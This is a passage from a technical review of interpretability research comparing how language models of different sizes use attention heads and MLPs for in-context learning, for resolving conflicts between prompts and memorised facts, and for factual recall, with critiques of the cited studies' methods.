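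*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of a shift even on a task closer to copying, predicting artificial sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way to do part of the task.

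Removing a group of heads reveals only their net effect, which can hide opposing effects within the group. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on tasks in which a hidden rule labels pairs of numbers A or B. Some of the heads that responded to the examples supported the right label and others opposed it. In one test on the smallest model, removing the supporters lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25 nats, and removing the opponents raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect.

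This is less of a problem for Yin and Steinhardt, who chose heads that raised the probability of the right answer on average across tasks. But Wang found that a group of heads can lower that probability on one task and raise it on another. A change in the net effect with model size could therefore come from some heads raising the probability more or from others lowering it less.

### Do function vector heads begin as induction heads?

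Yin and Steinhardt also examined saved versions of the seven Pythia models from different points in training. Strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads appeared at about 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

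Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning the simpler induction mechanism might help a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. However, some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may do several things at once, and their induction scores may fall as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt thought this less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot.

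To test whether induction heads must come first, Şahin and colleagues made copying less useful during training. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's design. For one, they left out the training signal at every token the model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. After 5,000 steps, this model correctly repeated random tokens 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. They left out the same number of tokens at random for a third model, which scored 93.5%, so having less to learn from does not by itself explain the drop in copying.

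The model trained without the copying signal still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that call for more than copying, such as naming the capital of a country, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model. It also developed function vector heads, which still mattered for its performance.

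This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. Weak ones may still help, because the training method did not eliminate them entirely. One head reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 heads in the normal model. Most of the ten heads with the highest induction scores lowered the logit of the token they attended to, so they were not copying it.

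In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short repeated sequences to the training data of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This strengthened induction heads but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. The removal result seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, but Sabry and Belz chose the heads by induction score alone, so some may also have encoded the task.

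### Recognising the task and learning the mapping

In few-shot classification, a model has to recognise which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and learn which inputs go with which label. The comparison of induction and function vector heads does not separate these two steps. Swapping the labels changes only the second, because the same two words remain possible.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that specialise in each step. Let $a$ be a head's output at the end of the prompt and $w_y$ the vector the model uses to compute the logit of label $y$. The label vectors together span a small region of activation space, and $Pa$ is the part of $a$ that lies in it. The two scores are

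$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average of } a \cdot (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

where the average is over the wrong labels. A *task recognition head* favours the set of labels as a whole, and a *task learning head* favours the right label over the others.

Most of the results come from Llama 3 8B, averaged over seven datasets. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

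The researchers also disrupted the steps by changing the prompts. When they scrambled the letters in the example texts, no mapping was left to learn. Removing the learning heads then made little difference, but removing the recognition heads still hurt performance a lot.

Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads, and removing the induction heads also made the model give answers that were not labels. This is plausible, because copying a label from the prompt produces a valid answer but not necessarily the right one. Yang and colleagues saw the overlap as agreeing with Yin and Steinhardt, but Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between the top induction and function vector heads, only a correlation between their scores.

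The large effect of removing induction heads from an 8-billion-parameter model also seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. This could be because Yang and colleagues removed induction heads even if they also encoded the task, and because they used classification tasks, in which the answer usually appears in the prompt. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require a new answer, such as a translation. The importance of induction heads may therefore depend on the task as well as the model's size.

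### Models above 7 billion parameters

Yin and Steinhardt's largest models have about 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues included models with 32 and 34 billion, but did not use exclusion to compare induction heads with function vector heads, so it is unclear whether the shift continues in larger models.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, did find function vector heads in much larger models. They studied Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion) on seven tasks in several prompt formats. In all four models, a few heads measurably affected the answer.

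However, the vectors these heads produced also depended on the prompt's format. For the same task, the vector from open-ended prompts was nearly orthogonal to the one from multiple-choice prompts, meaning that they had almost nothing in common. A different set of heads represented the task more consistently across formats, but had a weaker effect on the answer when the formats matched.

One test on the 70-billion-parameter model used the word "salty" in a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French. Adding an antonym vector extracted from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts instead favoured the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Anyone comparing function vectors between a small and a large model would therefore need the same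 prompt format for both.

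## A memorised fact against a false statement in the prompt

Statements in a prompt usually agree with what a model learned in training. In the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the two conflict. A model that copies from the prompt answers "London", and a model that recalls the fact answers "Warsaw". As with swapped labels, the answer suggests which method the model relies on.

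When the prompt contradicts a memorised fact, larger models tend to give the memorised answer more often than smaller ones do. The trend is the opposite for swapped labels, which larger models follow more readily. Researchers have studied the behaviour in many models but have barely compared the mechanism across sizes.

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make about 63,000 prompts. They ran these through Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and four sizes of GPT-2. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, first for countries that occur often in the training data and then, in still larger models, for rarer ones too.

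The researchers then searched three of the larger models for the attention heads responsible. For each head, they calculated how much more its output raised the logit of the memorised city than that of the city in the prompt. *Memory heads* favour the memorised city, and *context heads* favour the one in the prompt.

In Pythia-1.4B, a single memory head had a large effect. The unmodified model gave the prompt's city in 26% of cases and the memorised one in 43%. Multiplying the head's value vectors by a negative number, which reverses its contribution, changed these figures to 86% and 4%. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

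The head may have less to do with memory than these figures suggest. Nearly a third of the original answers named neither city, and most of those just repeated the country's name. After the intervention, the number of answers that began with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of these then gave the prompt's city. The intervention may therefore have worked partly by making the model repeat the prompt's sentence.

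The effect did not carry over to CounterFact, a dataset with many kinds of fact. Scaling the same head by the same amount made the model give fewer memorised answers, but also fewer answers from the prompt. The head's weights mostly promote words related to places, such as "Naples" and "Brazil", so it probably specialises in geography.

### The size trend in 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They added five other kinds of fact. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers, which would be +1 if the share always rose with size.

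| Kind of fact | Correlation with size | Average share of memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | +0.48 | 30% |
| Sport of an athlete | +0.80 | 22% |
| Author of a book | +0.81 | 18% |
| Headquarters of a company | +0.77 | 7% |
| Founder of a company | +0.81 | 7% |
| Official language of a country | +0.43 | 58% |
| All six together | +0.53 | 24% |

A small model might follow the prompt only because it never learned the fact. To check this, the researchers also asked for each fact without a false statement. Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any book's author. For capitals and official languages, models above about 1.4 billion parameters knew at least 85% of the answers. These two kinds of fact provide the fairest test, and they have the lowest correlations.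 Some of the stronger correlations probably reflect facts that the small models never knew.

The trend also varies between model families. It was positive for all six kinds of fact in the Qwen3 base models, but in Pythia it reversed for company headquarters. Even for capitals, Pythia's results do not change steadily with size. The next table shows how often each model preferred the false city to the right one, and how often it did so when the prompt said the capital is *not* that city.

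| Pythia model | "The capital of Poland is London" | "The capital of Poland is not London" |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% |

Resistance to the false statement peaks at 2.8 billion parameters, the size of the largest Pythia model that Yu and colleagues tested. The trend up to that size is much cleaner than the trend across the whole family.

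Adding "not" to the false statement made no real difference to the smallest model, which seems to favour whichever city the prompt mentions, but the largest model's preference for the false city fell from 51% to 9%. This is one of the few results that suggest the models compute different things, because here copying a city gives a different answer from using the meaning of the sentence. However, a model that does not know the capital has little reason to prefer the right city, even after reading that the capital isn't London.

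*Post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect. On average, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. The post-trained Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital with the standard question, but preferred it 95% of the time when the question was replaced with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The largest gap between any two of the five wordings grew from 23 points in Pythia-160M to 90 points in Pythia-12B. A size trend measured with one wording may therefore look quite different with another.

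Recent commercial models also change their answers when the instructions change. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by putting a single false sentence before factual questions. The models followed the false sentence 98 to 99% of the time, and almost as often for the best-known facts. In a test on 100 of the facts, they followed it only 6 to 12% of the time when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. So highly capable models can follow a false statement by default even when they are able to resist it.

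### How the false answer loses

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced how a memorised fact competes with a false statement in the prompt inside GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and applied the logit lens to see which layers and heads favoured "Apple" (the memorised answer) or "Google" (the answer in the prompt). In GPT-2 small, the two answers competed mainly in the later layers, and attention contributed more to this competition than the MLPs did.

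In GPT-2 small, two heads provided most of the support for the factual answer, "Apple", by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit. They are the same copy suppression heads that lower the score of "Mary" in the name task. Ablating both reduced the share of factual answers from 4.1% to 0.7%.

The term "memory head" calls for caution because some of these heads may not retrieve any fact. Yu and colleagues identified them by the difference between two logits, and a head that lowers "London" affects this difference in the same way as one that raises "Warsaw".

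Pythia-6.9B gave the factual answer 30% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-2 small. Ortu and colleagues raised the share to about 50% in both models by multiplying a few of these heads' attention to the false word by five. This required changing two attention values in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found that they depend on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, changing the second sentence to a question raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as intervening on the attention heads did. The original wording makes copying especially easy because the second sentence repeats the first.

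The intervention made factual answers more common than false ones only for prompts about cars, computers and telecoms. Many of the car and computer prompts contain the answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator", so a model can answer correctly without recalling much.

### Heads that exchange roles

A head's role can also change with the form of the false claim. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same falsehood. Of the four heads in Gemma-2b with the most influence as context heads on the single-sentence prompts, two acted as memory heads on the paragraph prompts. For one of these two, the effect on the probability of the false answer was 0.13 with the single sentence and 0.17 in the opposite direction with the paragraph.

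Interventions on several heads can also interfere with one another. In one test with paragraphs, intervening on the three most effective heads raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

Li and colleagues showed in a very simple transformer how one head can do both jobs. The model has two layers with one head each. The second can copy a token with the first head's help, as an induction head does, or attend to the subject of a stored fact. The model gives the memorised answer if

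$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and otherwise copies. Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ determine how strongly the second head attends to the token to be copied and to the subject, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ determine how strongly it then promotes the copied token and the stored answer. If a researcher removes the first head, the second can no longer find the token to copy and becomes a memory head.

In this model, training can change the answer just by strengthening the influence of either the memorised fact or the false statement. Likewise, a larger language model that stored facts more firmly could switch its answers from "London" to "Warsaw" through a change in that balance, without any new algorithm.

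Li and colleagues also developed a more reliable intervention, which records the outputs of selected heads in one run and adds scaled copies of them in a second run. It raised Gemma-2b's accuracy on prompts with the false paragraphs from 0.2% to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% the model scored without any false claim. The researchers chose the heads using only facts about capitals, but the method also worked on the other five kinds of fact. A model that almost always answers from the prompt can therefore still be able to produce the fact.

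### Does the mechanism change with size?

None of these studies compares the attention heads of a small and a large model from the same family across the range of sizes where behaviour differs. Yu and colleagues looked for memory heads in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 XL, but not in the smaller models, which mostly follow the prompt. Ortu and colleagues compared a small and a large model, but from different families. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to all their models and found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. The logit lens shows where the preference becomes readable but doesn't identify the computation that produces it.

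Behaviour is some indirect evidence for rebalancing. A model that answers "Warsaw" when there is no false statement and "London" when there is one must be able to both recall and copy. The same is true of Qwen3-14B, whose answers depend on the wording of the question. But if a small model never learned a fact, it can't recall it, so a larger model that knows the fact has gained something new.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer, and disabling it raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Larger models may use more heads for this task, but size is unlikely to be the main reason for the small effect, because Pythia-6.9B is almost as large and responded much more strongly to a similar intervention. The logit lens may also have missed important heads in Llama.

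*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that in larger models, the heads that matter for reproducing memorised text overlapped more between examples from the same subject area and less between examples from different areas. If recalling facts works similarly, a memory head found with capitals might be even less useful for other facts in a larger model. The study did not test prompts that contradict what a model has memorised.

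### Why the two size trends differ

In the Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the share of answers taken from the false statement fell with size, from 89% to 77%, 61% and 39%. Gao and Gao found that larger models follow swapped labels more in the same four models, so a difference between model families cannot explain the opposite trends.

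One possible explanation is that larger models store facts more strongly. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this in six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 122 kinds of question about real and invented people, places and other things. They measured how much added statements change a model's answers to a question $q$:

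$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A \mid c, q)\,\|\,p(A \mid q)\big)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of statement $c$, and KL measures how far the statement shifts the probabilities of the possible answers $A$. A score of zero means the statements have no effect. The smallest model was about equally easy to sway on real and invented subjects. Larger models were generally harder to sway on real subjects than on invented ones, as one would expect if they had memorised more about the real ones.

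Stronger storage alone cannot explain both trends, because the usual meanings of labels also have a stronger effect in the larger Qwen3 models, yet these models follow swapped labels more than the smaller ones do. Du and colleagues also found that as model size increased, a statement about the subject of the question became more persuasive relative to an unrelated one.

The amount of evidence in the prompt may matter too. The test with capitals uses one false statement, while prompts with swapped labels contain many consistent examples. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the falsehood twice, every Pythia model preferred the false city 85 to 97% of the time. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had preferred it only 29% of the time after one statement, so repetition can remove most of the larger models' resistance. This effect does not explain why larger models follow swapped labels *more* than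 small ones do, and repeating a sentence is not the same as giving several different examples.

The two tests also require different skills. A model can answer "London" just by copying a word from the prompt, which even very small models can do. To follow swapped labels, it has to learn which label goes with which kind of review and apply this to a new review. Larger models may be better at the harder part of each test, which is recalling the capital in the first and learning the new mapping in the second. This would fit the findings that recall improves with size and that examples have a growing influence in Qwen3, but it is an inference from separate experiments.

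Models may also respond differently when a prompt contradicts a fact than when it contradicts a convention. A prompt can reasonably redefine "positive" for one task, but "London is the capital of Poland" remains false in any prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between prompt and memory clearly impaired performance on tasks that depend on knowledge, but did little harm on tasks that need little of it. It did not compare facts with labelling conventions. A direct test could give the Qwen3 models equal numbers of false statements and swapped labels, and vary whether the prompt presents them as true or as rules for the task.

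## Recalling facts: which layers and parts do the work

When the prompt contains no false statement, a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" by recalling a fact stored in its weights. Researchers have looked for the layers and components that do this in models of about 0.1 to 20 billion parameters. The locations they found vary, but model size explains little of the variation. Within a family, models of different sizes mostly recall facts in similar places. Models of the same size from different families can recall facts in different places, and different methods can give different results for the same model.

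### Corrupting the subject and restoring it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
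3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues normally.

The effect of the restored activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The researchers traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalled correctly. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name had the largest effect at layer 15, where it raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

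Meng and colleagues tested the MLPs and attention heads separately, restoring the outputs of one or the other across ten neighbouring layers because restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

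An activation may have a large effect without containing the fact. It may only identify the building, while later layers supply the city. The researchers therefore added a *severing* test, in which they restored the residual stream but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, while restoring a later one worked nearly as well as before. They saw no such change when they kept the attention outputs corrupted instead.

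They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add stored information about it, and that attention in higher layers carries this information to the end of the prompt. This describes the average case, and individual prompts can differ. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name.

### Early attention in larger models

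Meng and colleagues also traced two smaller versions of GPT-2 and two larger models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In all of them, MLPs had a strong effect at the last token of the subject, though the effect peaked in different layers.

Unlike in GPT-2 XL, attention in the first few layers of the two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, also had a clear effect at that token. The researchers suggested that attention might store more facts in these models. Alternatively, because GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers) have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, they might have to gather the parts of a name within one or two layers.

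The follow-up paper *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied the severing test to GPT-J with 501 facts. Holding the MLPs at their corrupted values changed the results a lot, especially in layers 3 to 8, while doing the same to attention hardly changed them. The researchers concluded that early attention helps the model recognise the subject's name, and that the MLPs recall facts about the subject. When they tried to write new facts into GPT-J's weights, editing attention layers worked considerably worse than editing MLPs.

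On this reading, GPT-J follows the same steps as GPT-2 XL but gathers the name in fewer layers. The restoring test alone would suggest a larger difference between the models, with attention taking over some of the recall in GPT-J.

### From "France" to "Paris"

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied the end of the prompt instead of the subject. They found the same three steps in three sizes of GPT-2, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Given "The capital of France is", a few attention heads copy "France" to the last position. An MLP then amplifies what these heads wrote, and a later MLP shifts the residual stream from "France" towards "Paris".

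In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, "Paris" overtakes "France" at layer 10. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the gap between the two widens sharply from layer 27. This looks like the same step moved to a later layer, since it occurs roughly three-quarters or more of the way through both networks.

However, the evidence for the last step is indirect. Lv and colleagues estimated which part of the MLP's output was new rather than an amplified copy of what the heads wrote, and compared its direction with the direction from "France" to "Paris". The similarity was 0.95 in GPT-2 small and 0.82 in GPT-2 Large, where 1 is a perfect match. But they had first discarded everything outside the plane defined by the two words, which makes a close match easier to get.

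Their account also differs from Meng and colleagues' in the order of the steps. The model moves the subject and then retrieves the fact, rather than retrieving the fact at the subject and then moving it. One model could use both routes. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy the country also produces the names of capitals directly. So even if a small and a large model both show the three steps, they may depend on each route to different degrees.

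### Attention or MLPs?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 0.12 to 14 billion parameters. The tests used 100 facts that the models recalled correctly.

In the restoring test, early MLPs had the main effect in most GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen2.5 models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention had a large effect as well. For four small models, the researchers also identified the attention layer and the MLP layer where the effect was most concentrated. They severed each and measured how much of the restoring effect disappeared:

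| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLPs matter most in all four models, including the two Qwen-based ones. Choe and colleagues think that severing underestimates the importance of attention, because information blocked at one attention layer can still pass through others.

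They therefore ran a third test, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They counted how many of the model's 50 most likely words were related to the subject, using Wikipedia passages as a guide. Blocking early MLPs sharply reduced this count in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In the Qwen-based models, blocking early attention also reduced it sharply.

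This does not show whether attention recalls the facts in Qwen2.5. If early attention puts together the subject's name, blocking it would also keep the model from producing anything relevant. The same combination of a large restoring effect and a negligible severing effect had already appeared in GPT-J.

Choe and colleagues tested part of this explanation by repeating the restoring test with single-token subjects, which have no name to put together. Early attention remained important in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is evidence that name assembly isn't the whole explanation, but attention could still prepare the token for the MLPs in some other way.

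### What changes with size within a family

Choe and colleagues tested several sizes of model from most families, so we can look for an effect of size. In the table, "blocking" means setting the outputs of five layers to zero.

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Restoring test | Blocking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-J | 0.12 to 6 | Early MLPs; also early attention in GPT-2 Large | Early MLPs in most models |
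| Llama 3 | 1, 3 and 8 | Early MLPs | Early MLPs at 1 and 8; early attention at 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 | Early attention and early MLPs | Early attention in most models |
| DeepSeek, built on Qwen2.5 | 1.5, 7 and 14 | Early attention and early MLPs | Early attention at 1.5; unclear at 7; both at 14 |
| DeepSeek, built on Llama | 8 | No clear role for attention | Early MLPs |

The two clear exceptions, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-3B, do not follow a size trend. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL, the next smaller and next larger models than GPT-2 Large, show their family's usual pattern, and so do the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Each size has only one training run, so the exceptions could be due to the random seed.

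The number of layers does not explain the pattern either. If shallow networks had to concentrate their attention in the first layers, GPT-2 small, with only 12 layers, should show a clear attention effect at the subject there, but Choe and colleagues found none.

The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. They mostly kept their original model's pattern, so the original design or training seems to matter more than this later training, and both seem to matter more than size.

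### Grouped-query attention

Sohan Venkatesh argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention is responsible for much of the difference between families. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs. If each group contains $r$ query heads, head $i$ computes

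$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor$$

where $g$ is the number of the group and $d$ is the length of a query vector. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer in two groups, so heads 0 to 5 share one set of keys and values, and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

Venkatesh compared three sizes of Pythia, which uses standard attention, with three sizes of Qwen2.5. The tasks were the name task, copying from repeated random tokens, and recalling facts from a set of 493. In each model, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took. The last column uses only facts that all three models in a family knew.

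| Model | Name task | Copying | Facts the model knew | Facts all three sizes knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast between the families is large, but their removals are not directly comparable. In Qwen2.5, removing one set of keys and values disables all six or seven query heads that share it, so one removal in the name task disables more heads than the two to five removals that Pythia needed. In the copying task, six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable up to 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Counting disabled heads instead of removals leaves a clear contrast only for factual recall.

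The name-task counts are also fragile because the right name started out only slightly more likely than the wrong one. In the three Pythia models, the average logit difference was 0.29 to 0.55, which makes the right name less than twice as likely.

The effect of size in Pythia depends on which facts are tested. With the facts each model knew, the number of attention heads that must be removed to break recall falls steadily from 135 to 4 as the models get larger, which suggests that recall becomes more concentrated. With the shared facts, the number falls to 50 and then rises to 93. The 135 heads removed from Pythia-160M are nearly all of the 144 it has.

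Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The prompts differed too, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen2.5 answered questions. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, someone would have to train two models that are identical except that only one uses it.

The Llama results show that this type of attention does not by itself determine whether recall depends more on heads or on MLPs. The Llama 3 models use it, yet in most of Choe and colleagues' tests they depended on early MLPs, as GPT-2 XL did. Venkatesh's claim could still be right, because it is about how many heads a task needs. Venkatesh removed only attention heads, so the experiment cannot compare their importance for recall with that of MLPs.

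### Did recall move to layer 0?

The most important head for factual recall is in layer 4 of Qwen2.5-0.5B but in layer 0, the first layer, of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Removing all the attention heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93% in the largest. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, in which recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck above a critical size.

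The removal counts give little support to this description. Venkatesh writes that breaking recall in the smallest model took eight removals, but the results table lists one, the same as for the larger models. If the table is right, the circuit is no more concentrated in the larger models, and only its location differs.

The location may not be specific to facts either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important head for recall is head 6 in layer 0, and the five most important heads for the name task are heads 6 to 10 in the same layer. These heads all share one set of keys and values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the top heads for the two tasks again belong to a single group in layer 0. Because each group is essential both for recalling capitals and for tracking names in a sentence, it probably does something the model needs for most text.

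Venkatesh found that removing randomly chosen heads from the middle layers did no damage in the name task, so not every removal has the same effect. A better control would be to remove the layer 0 group and test whether the model can still predict ordinary text. The copying task cannot serve as this control, because Venkatesh ranked heads for it by where they attend, and the top-ranked heads were mostly in the middle of the network.

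The first layers are also important in models other than the larger Qwen2.5 ones. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* compared how much each layer matters for reproducing memorised text in several model families. The pattern of importance across layers differed between families, and almost the only common feature was that the first layers were highly important. In Pythia, importance generally declined from the first layer to the last at every size from 1 to 12 billion parameters.

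Choe and colleagues found the attention effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B concentrated in the fourth layer, not the first. The two results are compatible because Choe and colleagues changed activations at the last token of the subject, while Venkatesh removed heads at every token. Damage to the first layer at every token affects how the model processes the whole prompt. Changing the intervention can therefore shift where recall appears to happen within one model about as much as the supposed transition shifts it between two models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, He and colleagues transferred answers between prompts instead of removing heads. They needed two heads for capitals, whereas Venkatesh needed one removal.

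The smallest Qwen2.5 model may still really differ from the others, since it lost much less accuracy without layer 0. Removing layers 0 and 4 together left it with 12.7% accuracy, so each layer may partly compensate for the loss of the other. But a sharp threshold is hard to establish from one model below it and two above. Choe and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, including all three of Venkatesh's, and did not report a break between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

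### More than one route to the same fact

Searching for a single critical layer may be misleading. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts that each model knew. They first looked for where the model finishes processing the subject, by freezing the subject's representation at one layer and feeding it unchanged to all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly after freezing was, on average, 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3.

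They then tested which layers the model needs to reach this point. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed her representation through a few chosen layers and replaced the activations in the skipped layers with those from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, often not consecutive. A third of the paths in Llama and more than three-quarters of those in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer.

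When the researchers extended the search into later layers, they found a second path for about 80% of the facts in each model. These backup paths were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen3. In about a third of cases, the researchers could combine the start of one path with the end of the other.

It is unclear whether the models use the backup paths when nobody intervenes, but these paths complicate comparisons between models of different sizes. If one experiment detects the main path in a small model and another detects a backup path in a large one, recall will seem to happen deeper in the large model even if both models contain both paths.

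Where a path appears to end also depends on the intervention. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with an earlier representation of the same subject, instead of one of a different person, the backup paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. This shift of almost four layers is slightly larger than the difference between the main paths of Llama and Qwen3. The average number of layers in a path barely changed, so it may be a more reliable basis for comparison than location.

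### Depth relative to the size of the network

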